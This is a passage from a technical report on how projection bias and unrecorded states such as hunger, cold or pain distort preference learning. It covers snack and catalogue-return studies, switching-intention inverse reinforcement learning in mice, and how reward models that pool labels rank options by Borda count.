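The designer can't estimate α from these two cells and has to take it from another study. The transcription experiment mentioned earlier put α between 0.27 and 0.53, which gives estimates from 67% to 90%, compared with an observed 78%. These estimates vary widely, but all of them adjust the uncorrected 56% in the right direction.

A designer with only the two mismatched cells is much worse off. The difference between them equals (1 − 2α) times the true difference between the states. In the snack data this difference is 14 points, and what it implies depends almost entirely on the borrowed α:

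| Borrowed α | Implied true difference | Implied unhealthy share, hungry and satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 56% and 42% |
| 0.27 | 30 points | 64% and 34% |
| 0.37 | 54 points | 76% and 22% |
| 0.42 | 88 points | 93% and 5% |
| 0.45 | 140 points | impossible |

At α = 0.5 the method fails completely because every prediction lies halfway between the two states, so the mismatched cells are equal however much the true preferences differ. Above 0.5 the order reverses, and satisfied people choosing for a hungry self pick fewer unhealthy snacks than hungry people choosing for a satisfied self. The estimates for snacks, mugs and tedious work are all fairly close to 0.5 or straddle it. For mugs, what owners would accept and what non-owners would pay differed by $4.52, but their guesses about each other differed by only 46 cents.

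A borrowed α may also go out of date. In Zhang's experiment on tiredness, the difference between tired and fresh participants had largely disappeared by the second session, two days later. A correction fitted to the first session would have introduced an error into the second.

### Algorithms that infer preferences and biases together

A learner can try to infer both the bias and the preferences from the same choices, instead of borrowing an estimate of the bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats this person's choices as roughly optimal may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

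The researchers wrote short programs that simulated a person walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal. Each simulated person had utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones were open, and some randomness in their choices. Some also discounted delayed rewards, so a reward d steps away counted for 1 / (1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how strongly they discount. People who discount like this may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and give in. The researchers called these people naive if they don't foresee this and sophisticated if they do. Sophisticated people may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

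To infer preferences from an observed walk, the algorithm began with a broad range of possible people, calculated how likely each would be to take that walk, and raised or lowered their probabilities accordingly. In one test, a person ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, but took a detour around the doughnut shop on the café trip. The detour makes sense for someone who prefers the café and doesn't trust themselves. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, although counting choices would favour doughnuts.

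Both figures are close to an even split, so this is weak evidence that the algorithm finds the right answer. But it shows that adding a bias to a model can change the preferences inferred from the same choices. Evans and colleagues used human judgments as their standard because nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary walker, and they wanted later work to find a better standard. They also specified in advance which errors the algorithm could infer, and these included false beliefs and this kind of discounting but not projection bias.

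Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, set out to learn each customer's projection bias from online purchase records. In their problem, a customer wants one item, such as a video game, and the shop offers it in a discounted bundle with another. Whether the bundle is worth buying depends on the probability p that the customer will need the extra item later. Li and Zhao estimate p from past purchases and assume that the customer acts as if the probability were p raised to some power. A power of 1 means no bias. If p is 0.25, a power of 0.5 turns it into 0.5, and a power of 2 turns it into about 0.06. They call this power α, but it differs from the α in the 2003 model, where 0 means no bias.

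They report that Probe predicted purchases better than existing methods. They departed from the 2003 formula partly because it requires the customer's true future preferences, which a shop may not have. But without measuring those preferences, the power can reflect almost any reason for liking bundles. A customer who collects games or loves a bargain will buy more bundles than p suggests, and the model will record this as an overestimate of future need. Nothing in Probe's formula depends on the customer's state at the time of purchase either. The better predictions may be useful to a shop, but they are poor evidence that Probe measures projection.

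*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends joint inference to language models that make decisions over several rounds of a game. It estimates a model's preferences together with its tendency to repeat itself, how far ahead it plans and how often it lapses, so that uncertainty about these habits carries over into the estimated preferences.

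Chatbot training commonly assumes a certain level of rationality, meaning how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets this level separately for each response, and argues that setting it for a whole scenario would also discount the answers of people who avoided the bias. A designer could lower the level to give less weight to what hungry people say about a later meal. But a projected answer errs in a known direction, and reducing its weight discards that information.

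### Many explanations for the same choices

Another explanation fits the snack percentages about as well as projection does. People choosing for an unfamiliar state may just choose more randomly, without leaning toward their present tastes. Randomness pulls every share toward 50%, and projection would do the same to the mismatched answers here because the true shares, 78% and 26%, are on opposite sides of 50%. The observed mismatched shares were 56% and 42%. If randomness reduced the log-odds of the true shares to a quarter of their size, the mismatched shares would be about 58% and 43%. Projection with a single α of 0.37 gives 59% and 45%.

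Separating the two explanations would require snacks that most people prefer in both states, but by a larger majority in one. Suppose 90% of hungry people and 60% of satisfied people truly want crisps. Projection would push the share of hungry people who choose crisps for their satisfied selves above 60%, and randomness would push it below. Other evidence favours projection. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's counting task, predictors guessed a number of rounds, which has no natural midpoint, and those who guessed again after tiring lowered guesses that had been accurate. But an algorithm given only the four snack percentages would have no good reason to choose projection over randomness.

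*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It splits a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, an office worker who always takes crisps may love crisps and choose perfectly, hate crisps and choose as badly as possible, or care about nothing and take crisps by reflex. More observations can't distinguish between these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the worker would do in every situation.

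Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The absurd explanations are among the shortest, since "the person wants whatever they do" takes hardly any code beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of human biases is longer, and reversing both its planner and reward function gives an account of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone can't supply.

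*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, still lists this problem as a basic difficulty for both fields. The problem hasn't prevented useful applications, however. The survey describes a system that learned drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. Presumably it helps that drivers usually want to arrive soon, so a learner can assume they are roughly rational. This report is concerned with cases where that assumption is false.

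Changing a person's situation, instead of just observing their choices, can sometimes help identify a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Suppose a user overlooks one win in five, so that a machine that pays out half the time seems to pay out 40% of the time. An observer who sees only which machines the user picks can never distinguish this user from an unbiased one whose machine does pay out 40% of the time. Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. If the observer forces a long enough run of losses on a favoured machine, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user who explains losses away keeps playing. This test doesn't expose the user who overlooks wins, because that user still notices losses.

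An experimenter who varies the state in which people make judgments is also intervening, and learns more than by only observing what people eat for lunch. But the snack data show that even an intervention can produce results that fit more than one explanation.

Correcting for a bias that people don't have can introduce a large error. Suppose people predicted their tastes perfectly, so the 14-point difference between the mismatched cells was real. A designer who assumed an α of 0.4 would multiply that difference by five and conclude that hungry and satisfied people differ by 70 points. The evidence on whether to model bias at all is mixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites work in which explicitly modeling people's irrationality led to better inferences than assuming they were rational. Biechy and colleagues describe earlier work in which a fixed, known model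 of irrationality could either help or hinder.

### Whether matched answers supply the anchor

The natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a preference learner can collect matched judgments as well as mismatched ones. Projection can't distort matched judgments, because the two states in the formula are the same, so they reveal the person's true preferences. Comparing them with mismatched judgments then reveals the bias. The calculation of α from the snack data relied on this reasoning. Assuming that matched judgments reveal true preferences is itself normative, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect, but the assumption is modest.

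The simple projection model fails if the office workers' choices a week later are taken as their true preferences. On the day, about 90% of the hungry people and 76% of the satisfied people took an unhealthy snack, averaging over the groups in each state. These were also matched judgments, with no delay to distort them. The model predicts that the rate for each mismatched advance choice is a weighted average of these two rates, so it should lie between 76% and 90%. The actual rates were 42% for hungry people choosing for a satisfied self and 56% for the reverse. Solving for α gives −2.4 and 2.4 respectively, both outside the allowed range of 0 to 1.

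The missing factor is the immediacy effect, which need not bias the estimate of α. All four advance choices had the same delay, so if the delay reduced the appeal of unhealthy snacks equally in every group, its effect cancels when one advance choice is subtracted from another. The matched advance choices are then a valid baseline for measuring projection, even if they poorly predict what people will eat.

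It is uncertain whether the delay affected every group equally. In percentage points, the effect was unequal. Being hungry at delivery raised the unhealthy share by 33 points when people chose a week ahead but by only 14 points when they chose on the day, and Read and van Leeuwen's analysis found this difference significant (p = 0.01). Some of the difference may be a ceiling effect in the hungry groups. On the log-odds scale, the immediacy effect was about 1.2 in the group that was hungry both times and 1.9 in the group that was satisfied both times, a difference that chance could produce in groups of 50. The log-odds results are therefore consistent with the assumption of an equal effect, but mostly because the experiment was too small to test it well.

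A larger experiment that measured projection and the immediacy effect separately would test the assumption better, but it would not settle which of the measured effects count as errors. Loewenstein and colleagues treat true preferences as consistent over time and attribute changes of plan to misprediction. They point out that in models of present bias, true preferences are themselves inconsistent, and a person may be fully aware of the inconsistency.

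A canteen manager who had measured both effects perfectly would still have to decide whether the satisfied staff's true demand for unhealthy snacks was the 26% they asked for or the 70% they took.

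## Purchase and behaviour records as evidence of a person's state

Most systems that learn preferences use records of orders, returns, clicks or movements, which don't show how the person felt at the time or whether they had eaten. Economists get around this by using other recorded data that varies with the person's state, such as the weather. Biologists can't ask a mouse whether it is thirsty, so they have turned to algorithms that infer a hidden state from behaviour alone.

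### Coats ordered on cold days

When hunger isn't recorded, the time of day can serve as a proxy for it. Read and van Leeuwen used it this way, and a supermarket could do the same with the times on its receipts. Schilbach's (2020) MIT lecture *Psychology and Economics* describes studies that varied shoppers' hunger directly, for instance by giving a random sample a candy bar at the entrance. Hungrier shoppers tended to buy more food, especially junk food. Schilbach doesn't regard this as unambiguous evidence of projection bias. A hungry shopper may be planning a larger dinner that evening, and shoppers rarely return groceries, so the receipts don't show who regretted buying them.

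In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return a cold-weather item when the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F (about 17°C) lower.

Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, shows why projection bias would produce this pattern. Suppose a coat will last for T days, is worth μ̄ on an average day, and is worth μ₁ today. Someone who predicts accurately will pay up to μ₁ + (T − 1)μ̄. Someone with projection bias of size α will pay up to

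μ₁ + (T − 1)[μ̄ + α(μ₁ − μ̄)].

Suppose the coat lasts for 100 days and is worth €1 on an average day, €3 on a freezing day and nothing on a mild one. An accurate shopper would pay at most €102 on a freezing day and €99 on a mild one. With α = 0.4, a biased shopper would pay up to about €181 on the freezing day and €59 on the mild one. At a price of €120, the biased shopper would mistakenly buy the coat on the freezing day, when it is worth only €102.

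A shopper usually has many chances to buy a coat, and will buy one if any of those days is cold enough. Bushong concludes that people will often buy things they shouldn't and will seldom fail to buy things they should. Purchase records therefore overrepresent the days when people valued the product most. A learner that treats these records as a fair sample of the customer's states will overestimate how much the customer wants coats.

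Extra coat orders on cold days would not by themselves show projection, because people also discover on cold days that their old coat needs replacing. Returns are more informative, because the weather on the day of the order should not affect whether someone who predicted accurately keeps the coat once it arrives. Schilbach adds that the test has to control for the temperature on the day of arrival, because a coat looks less attractive in warmer weather, whatever the weather was when it was ordered.

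One rival explanation is that the people who order on cold days differ from those who order on warmer days. Someone stuck indoors with a catalogue may order more casually and send more back, without misjudging their future tastes. Comparing several orders from the same household would help separate the two explanations.

The effect is small. If 3.95 percent is a relative increase, it would raise returns from 20 per 100 orders to about 20.8. This may understate the bias, because outdoor temperature is only a rough measure of how cold a customer feels indoors, and because some people keep items they regret buying rather than send them back. Since about 20 of those 20.8 returns would have happened anyway, a learner can't tell which orders were mistakes caused by the weather.

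Customers who return a coat are also judging it in a particular state, which depends partly on that day's weather. In the example above, a biased customer on a mild day values the coat at €59 when it is really worth €99, so some customers will return coats they should have kept.

### Convertibles and smog

Meghan Busse and her colleagues, in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), found that the choice of a convertible or a four-wheel drive depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. In Schilbach's summary, people bought more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel drives in bad weather, after allowing for the time of year. They were also more likely to return a convertible bought on a fine day or a four-wheel drive bought on a bad one.

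Weather might affect car sales for ordinary reasons. A test drive on ice gives a buyer real information about four-wheel drive. Dealers may also adjust prices and stock. Schilbach reproduces a newspaper report that the average advertised price of a used convertible fell from £17,286 in May to £15,944 in August of one year. Busse and her colleagues judged that none of the rational explanations they considered could fully account for the effects.

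They were left with two psychological explanations, projection bias and salience. If salience is the cause, sunshine draws the buyer's attention to the folding roof, which then gets too much weight compared with, say, the boot space. Both explanations predict regret when the weather changes, but they need different remedies. To correct for projection bias, a designer needs to know how far the buyer's state was from its usual level, whereas reminding the buyer about the boot space might be enough to correct for salience.

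It is less clear that air pollution, the proxy used in a study of health insurance, measures a bodily or emotional state at all. *Something in the Air* (Chang, Huang and Wang, 2018) compares daily air pollution with sales and cancellations of insurance contracts. When pollution was one standard deviation higher, sales that day were 7.2% higher. Buyers could then cancel for free during a cooling-off period. If pollution during this period was one standard deviation lower than on the day of the order, the probability of cancelling was 4.0% higher. The cancellations serve the same purpose as the returned coats. Measuring pollution relative to the day of the order fits projection bias well, because the bias depends on the difference between the two states.

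CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance?* describes a later study by Jaimie Lien and colleagues that reached a different conclusion. They examined nearly 2 million policies from almost 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016. Purchases of supplementary health insurance again rose with pollution. For critical-illness policies, however, pollution affected the timing of purchases but not the total number. Media coverage of pollution's harms best explained the timing. Lien thinks the smog reminds households of a need they really have.

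Her team also surveyed more than 1,000 people and found no evidence that they based their expectations of future pollution on current pollution. The team took this as evidence against projection bias, but projection bias is an error in predicting one's future tastes, and the survey covered only expectations of future pollution.

The cancellations are some evidence against the reminder account, since someone with a real need for insurance would still have that need after the air cleared. They don't rule it out, because attention can fade within days. Chen, Yuan and Zhang, in *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, used the gradual rollout of China's real-time pollution monitoring and found that higher pollution made households more likely to buy private insurance once the readings were public. People could already see and smell smog before then, so at least part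 of the response probably came from the information in the readings.

The insurance record therefore has at least three possible explanations: smog made people want insurance more, made them think they were more likely to fall ill, or prompted them to make a purchase they had been putting off. Only the first is a change in preference. A learner that used pollution as a proxy for fear would treat all three alike.

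A purchase may depend on the person's state during an earlier experience as well as their state when they buy. Schilbach also describes attribution bias, in which people judge something by the state they were in when they last experienced it. They are more likely to return to a restaurant they first tried when hungry, more likely to rate a film badly if they were tired when they saw it, and less likely to recommend a zoo if it rained during their visit. A recommender system that checked only current conditions, such as today's weather, would miss these effects.

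### Inferring which reward is active

Where there is no suitable proxy, researchers can try to infer the state from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the person or animal acted to get as much reward as possible over time. The standard version fits a single reward function to the whole record. If a mouse runs to a water spout, drinks and goes home, that function has to make both the spout and home attractive at once, and it can't represent the order in which the mouse wanted them.

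Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead fit several reward functions and infer which one was active at each step. They call each of these an intention, and the method PRISM. For a mouse in a maze, it works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the number of intentions, K. The algorithm starts with a rough reward function for each, where r_k(x, a) is the reward under intention k for taking action a at location x.
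2. For each intention, the algorithm calculates the full value of every action, including what it leads to: Q_k(x, a) = r_k(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) max Q_k(x′, a′). Here P is the probability of arriving at x′, the sum runs over possible next locations, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ discounts the future. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its Q. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q in place of the score.
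3. A small recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next, reads each location and action and gives every intention a weight.
4. The algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed action under that intention, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
5. It refits each reward function, counting every step in proportion to the probability that the intention was active, and retrains the network to match. It then goes back to step 2 and repeats until the results settle.

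Suppose the network gives water-seeking a weight of 0.7 and going home a weight of 0.3 at some junction. The mouse then turns away from the water. The probability of this turn is 0.1 if the mouse is seeking water and 0.8 if it is going home. The probability that it is going home therefore rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.77, so the turn counts mostly toward the reward function for going home.

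Refitting a reward function is fairly direct because the formula in step 2 also works in reverse. If a mouse under one intention turns left three times as often as right, the Q of turning left must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Subtracting the discounted value of where each turn leads gives the difference in immediate reward. In the maze, Sheng and colleagues needed about 140 rounds, which took around five minutes on a laptop graphics processor.

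### Why satiation and fatigue need memory

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method from the same group, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), which uses a simpler rule for switching. HIQL also has several reward functions and a hidden variable, but its hidden variable follows a Markov chain, so the chance of switching at the next step depends only on the current intention.

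A constant chance of switching between states fits satiation badly. If the chance of switching from thirsty to tired is 5% per step, a mouse that has drunk twenty times is no closer to stopping than one that has just arrived. Averaging over many mice can hide this problem. The share of mice still thirsty falls smoothly to about 36% after twenty steps, which looks like thirst wearing off even though no single mouse is gradually becoming less thirsty. To represent satiation or fatigue properly, a model needs to track what has accumulated, such as water drunk or distance run.

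SWIRL, which Ke and colleagues proposed in 2025, partly addresses this. As Sheng and colleagues describe it, the chance of switching also depends on the animal's location, and the reward can depend on the last few locations. But SWIRL stores this history by treating every sequence of locations as a separate state. In a maze with 127 locations, there are 16,129 possible sequences of two locations and more than two million of three. Such short sequences may be enough to represent that the animal has just left the water spout, but not that it has been drinking all afternoon.

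| Method | What the chance of an intention depends on | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL | The previous intention | None beyond the previous intention |
| SWIRL | The previous intention and the location | A short, fixed window of past locations, used in the reward |
| PRISM | The output of a recurrent network | A learned summary of the path so far |

Sheng and colleagues tested the value of memory in a simulated five-by-five grid, where an agent meets barriers on its way to a goal. A hidden frustration counter goes up by one at each barrier, and the chance that the agent gives up and heads back is 15% times the count, up to 90%. PRISM's estimates followed the counter, switching sharply after repeated barriers, and PRISM predicted held-out paths slightly better than HIQL did.

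Memory improved the recovered rewards modestly in a world designed to require it. One measure of error is the difference in value between the recovered and the true behaviour, judged by the true rewards. For an agent that had given up, this error was 5.60 with PRISM, 6.12 with HIQL and 6.74 with a single reward function, and the margins of error for PRISM and HIQL overlap. For an agent still heading for the goal, the single reward function did best, at 2.06 compared with 2.40 for PRISM, despite the paper's claim that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions.

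### Thirsty and tired mice

All three methods have been applied to the same recordings of mice moving freely for seven hours through a dark maze with water at one end point. Ten of the mice had restricted access to water beforehand and ten did not.

Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to each group separately, holding back 20% of the paths for testing. In both groups, a model with two intentions scored best on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. For the water-restricted mice, the researchers named one intention "thirsty", which led straight to the water, and the other "tired", which led back to the entrance, where the mouse stayed. "Thirsty" dominated at the start of a path and gradually gave way to "tired", and the mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than back again. The mice with free access to water had an "exploring" intention instead of "thirsty", and at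 each step of exploring they were more likely to switch to "tired" than to continue.

HIQL predicted the held-out paths better than an older method in which rewards change smoothly over time. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that animals switch between goals in steps. But HIQL also did better in their simulated grid when it had only one intention and so could not switch, which weakens that conclusion. They attributed that result to HIQL's better way of solving for the reward. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that hard divisions introduce artificial boundaries. They model behaviour as a mixture of components whose weights vary smoothly, and several components can be active at once. Smooth change seems more natural for fatigue, since people and presumably mice can be slightly tired.

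PRISM identified three intentions in the water-restricted mice: seeking water, going home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on held-out steps was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means that PRISM gave the action the mouse took a typical probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. A single reward function gave about 42%, and picking at random among the four actions would give 25%. Switching rewards therefore capture something real about the mice, but nearly half the probability still went to actions they didn't take.

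PRISM's lead over SWIRL may be overstated. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the held-out score uses the same weights, each weight already reflects the action that the model is supposed to predict, which gives PRISM an unfair advantage. PRISM also works only on complete recordings, so a shop could use such a method to analyse last month's customers but not to tell whether the person now at the checkout is hungry.

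### What the fitted components mean

Nobody measured how tired the mice were. "Tired" is the researchers' name for a reward function that favours the entrance, but Zhu and colleagues say the mice returned because they had drunk enough, which is satiation, not fatigue. The PRISM paper, which Zhu co-wrote, calls the corresponding intention "home". The name doesn't affect the predictions, but it would matter a great deal to a designer who planned to discount tired people's choices.

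The number of components is also partly a choice. Sheng and colleagues found that the fit on held-out paths kept improving up to six intentions, the most they tried, but they chose three, partly because the maze had two obvious goals. They also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, which it split into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. These are stages of a task, so the distinct segments an algorithm finds in someone's behaviour need not be visceral states such as hunger or fatigue.

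An outside measurement can help check what an algorithm infers. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a check on 159 recordings of mice moving around an arena with no explicit rewards. The researchers inferred rewards from the movements alone and compared them with measured dopamine, a brain chemical whose release carries signals related to reward. The correlation was around 0.3, which is better than nothing but accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Researchers might similarly compare "tired" with sleep or heart rate. The water restriction already offers a rough check on "thirsty". The check would be stronger if researchers fitted both groups of mice together, without telling the algorithm which mice were restricted, and "thirsty" still appeared mainly in the restricted group.

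These methods can also misclassify a change of belief as a change of reward. In another experiment that Zhu and colleagues analysed, nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters switched the spouts whenever a mouse had learned which one gave water. With three intentions, HIQL produced one that the researchers called "exploration", in which the mouse always chose the opposite side from last time. This intention appeared mostly just after a switch. An obvious interpretation is that the mouse wanted water throughout and had become unsure which spout gave it. But HIQL doesn't model beliefs separately, so it represents the mouse's uncertainty as a new reward function.

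The same confusion could arise with people. Schilbach notes that 41% of American smokers in 2000 stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months. A model with switching rewards might describe a smoker as alternating between wanting to smoke and wanting to be a non-smoker. On Schilbach's account, the smoker tries to quit when cravings are weak because they expect resisting to stay easy, and gives up when cravings are strong because they expect it to stay hard. Because the craving and the forecast change together, a record of cigarettes smoked can't separate them. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, except that the smoker's hidden state must also be inferred.

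Even a correct inference about a person's state would leave out her considered view. In Schilbach's account of anaesthesia in childbirth, women who change their minds and request it during labour regret the request afterwards, but the hospital's treatment record contains only the request. An algorithm might correctly infer from a patient's behaviour that she was in severe pain when she made the request, yet that pain could be her reason for either endorsing the request or disowning it. A customer who orders a coat in a frost and returns it in a thaw leaves a fuller record, with one judgment from each state. It still doesn't show which judgment she thinks should count, because nobody asked her.

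## What a reward model learns when the state is not recorded

The dates on coat orders and returns give at least some indication of how cold the customer was. The comparisons that developers use to train reward models usually lack even that. A judgment made in pain looks the same in the data as one made in comfort, so a developer who fits one score to both pools the two states, often without realising it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for this problem.

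### One score for two states

Suppose a person's choices in each state s follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r(x, y | s), and a share p(s) of the comparisons come from that state. A learner that can't see the state observes only the average probability

P̄(y over y′) = Σ p(s) σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)),

where the sum runs over the states. It then fits a single score r̂ so that σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) comes as close as possible to P̄. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the same kind of average over annotators. The mathematics is the same for five people as for one person in five states, so results about groups of annotators carry over.

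Consider a patient who chooses between mild and strong pain relief. The strong drug makes her drowsy, so when she is calm she prefers the mild one by 1 unit and picks the strong one 27% of the time. In pain, she prefers the strong drug by 6 units and picks it 99.8% of the time. If 20% of her labels come from times when she is in pain, the learner sees her choose the strong drug with probability

0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.998 ≈ 0.415.

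The strong drug loses 58.5% of the comparisons, so the model ranks the mild one first, with a learned difference (strong minus mild) of ln(0.415 / 0.585) ≈ −0.34. But her average utility is higher for the strong drug, by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 units.

| Share of labels from pain | Pooled probability of choosing strong | Learned difference (strong − mild) | Average utility difference (strong − mild) |
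|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | −0.66 | −0.3 |
| 20% | 41% | −0.34 | +0.4 |
| 30% | 49% | −0.05 | +1.1 |
| 40% | 56% | +0.24 | +1.8 |

The strong drug has the higher average utility once more than about 14% of the labels come from pain, but the pooled model ranks it first only above about 32%, so the two rankings differ between those shares. These are shares of labels, not of her time, and people in severe pain probably answer few questions.

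The disagreement arises because the learner averages probabilities, and a probability can't exceed 1 however strong the preference is. If she preferred the strong drug by 60 units instead of 6 when in pain, average utility would favour it by 11.2 units, but the learned difference would still be −0.34.

Later training can magnify such an error, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In the idealised case, training multiplies each option's original probability by e^(βr̂) and then rescales the results, where r̂ is the option's score and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the system originally recommended both drugs equally often, a β of 1 would make it recommend the mild one 1.4 times as often as the strong one, and a β of 10 about 31 times as often.

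### Pooling as a voting rule

With three or more options, a single score for each option usually can't match all the averaged probabilities at once, so it's less obvious which option will come first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. Hidden context is information that affects people's judgments but that the model doesn't receive, such as the day of the week. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats an option drawn at random from those on offer.

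Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a reward model ranks options by Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons and that the model can give any option any score. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate equals its win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. Otherwise, changing the option's score would improve the fit. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so options with higher Borda counts get higher scores. They trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also treat preference learning as a voting rule that developers apply even when they intend to stay neutral.

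Because the opponents are drawn at random, the ranking depends on which options the learner shows. Suppose the patient can also have an injection. When calm, she values the mild drug, the strong drug and the injection at 1, 0 and −5, because she dislikes needles. In pain, she values them at 0, 6 and 3. If the injection makes up a tenth of the options shown and the two drugs share the rest equally, the mild drug has a Borda count of 0.57 and the strong one 0.51. If the injection makes up half, the counts are 0.68 and 0.72, so the strong drug ranks first. Her opinion of the two drugs hasn't changed, but the mild one is now compared more often with the injection, which she prefers to it when she is in pain.

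*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) checks how common this is, using preferences estimated from 19 Pew surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions and the top answer for 136.

Borda count also favours broadly acceptable options over those that some judges love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous if it lets a small group dominate. Similarly, an intense craving might outweigh many calm judgments if it were given full weight. A developer who pools judgments from different states guards against this without intending to, but also discounts severe pain.

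Some developers go further and keep only the majority label for each pair, as Halpern and colleagues describe. With enough labels from this patient, the majority would always favour the mild drug, and the judgments she made in pain would disappear from the data.

Pooling preserves preferences that hold in every state. If someone prefers one option to another in every state, that option does better against any opponent, so it gets the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) applies this to safety, showing that if everyone in a crowd avoids unsafe behaviour strongly enough, a single reward model learns to penalise it. A learner therefore doesn't need to know a patient's state to learn that she never wants a lethal dose. Where people disagree, however, whoever contributes the most data can determine the ranking. When one group in Lin and Brown's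 simulations supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward favoured that group's goal.

Pooling can also rank options by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does so when the hidden context acts as random noise, independent between options and with the same distribution for each. Pain doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the value of the strong drug much more than the value of anything else.

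### Why more labels do not help

A second patient might be in pain just as often as the first but prefer the mild drug by 0.34 units in every state. Both patients choose the strong drug in 41% of comparisons. Average utility favours the strong drug for the first patient and the mild one for the second, but a learner given only anonymous choices gets the same data from both. It will therefore rank the drugs wrongly for one of the patients, however many labels it collects.

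Shirali and colleagues proved that, with at least two options and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking of options by average utility without information about who gave which label. Their proof holds for any continuous relation between utility and choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who choose without random error. If the types of user are replaced by one person's states, a learner can't find the ranking by average utility unless the data contain some information about the state.

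That information can be quite limited. Suppose the learner's only information is that two answers came from the same sitting and that the patient considered the question afresh each time. The first patient would choose the strong drug both times in about 26% of sittings, and the second in about 17%, so the learner could tell them apart without a record of who was in pain.

Shirali and colleagues use linked answers like these to estimate how much preferences vary between types, then correct the pooled fit. The correction is an approximation that works best when the types don't differ much. For the first patient, whose preferences differ by 7 units between states, the correction would move the learned difference from −0.34 to about −0.55, further from the correct +0.4.

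Shirali and colleagues also consider collecting a label from every type on every pair. Training only on the pairs where all types agree recovers the average reward. In a test with chatbot responses and three invented preferences about length, a reward model trained this way matched the ranking by average reward in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. But the method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which can be most of the data. If the patient judged every pair once when calm and once in pain, her two answers about these drugs would agree only 27% of the time. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation and storage.

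Detecting that something is missing from the labels is easier than identifying what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score, then measured how much of the variation the responses themselves explained. The share was 0.89 for labels about helpfulness alone and 0.77 for labels about harmlessness alone, but it fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two kinds without marking which was which. A developer who saw a similar fall might suspect that judgments depend on something unrecorded, but couldn't tell from the fall whether the cause was hunger or unclear instructions.

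### Giving the model the state

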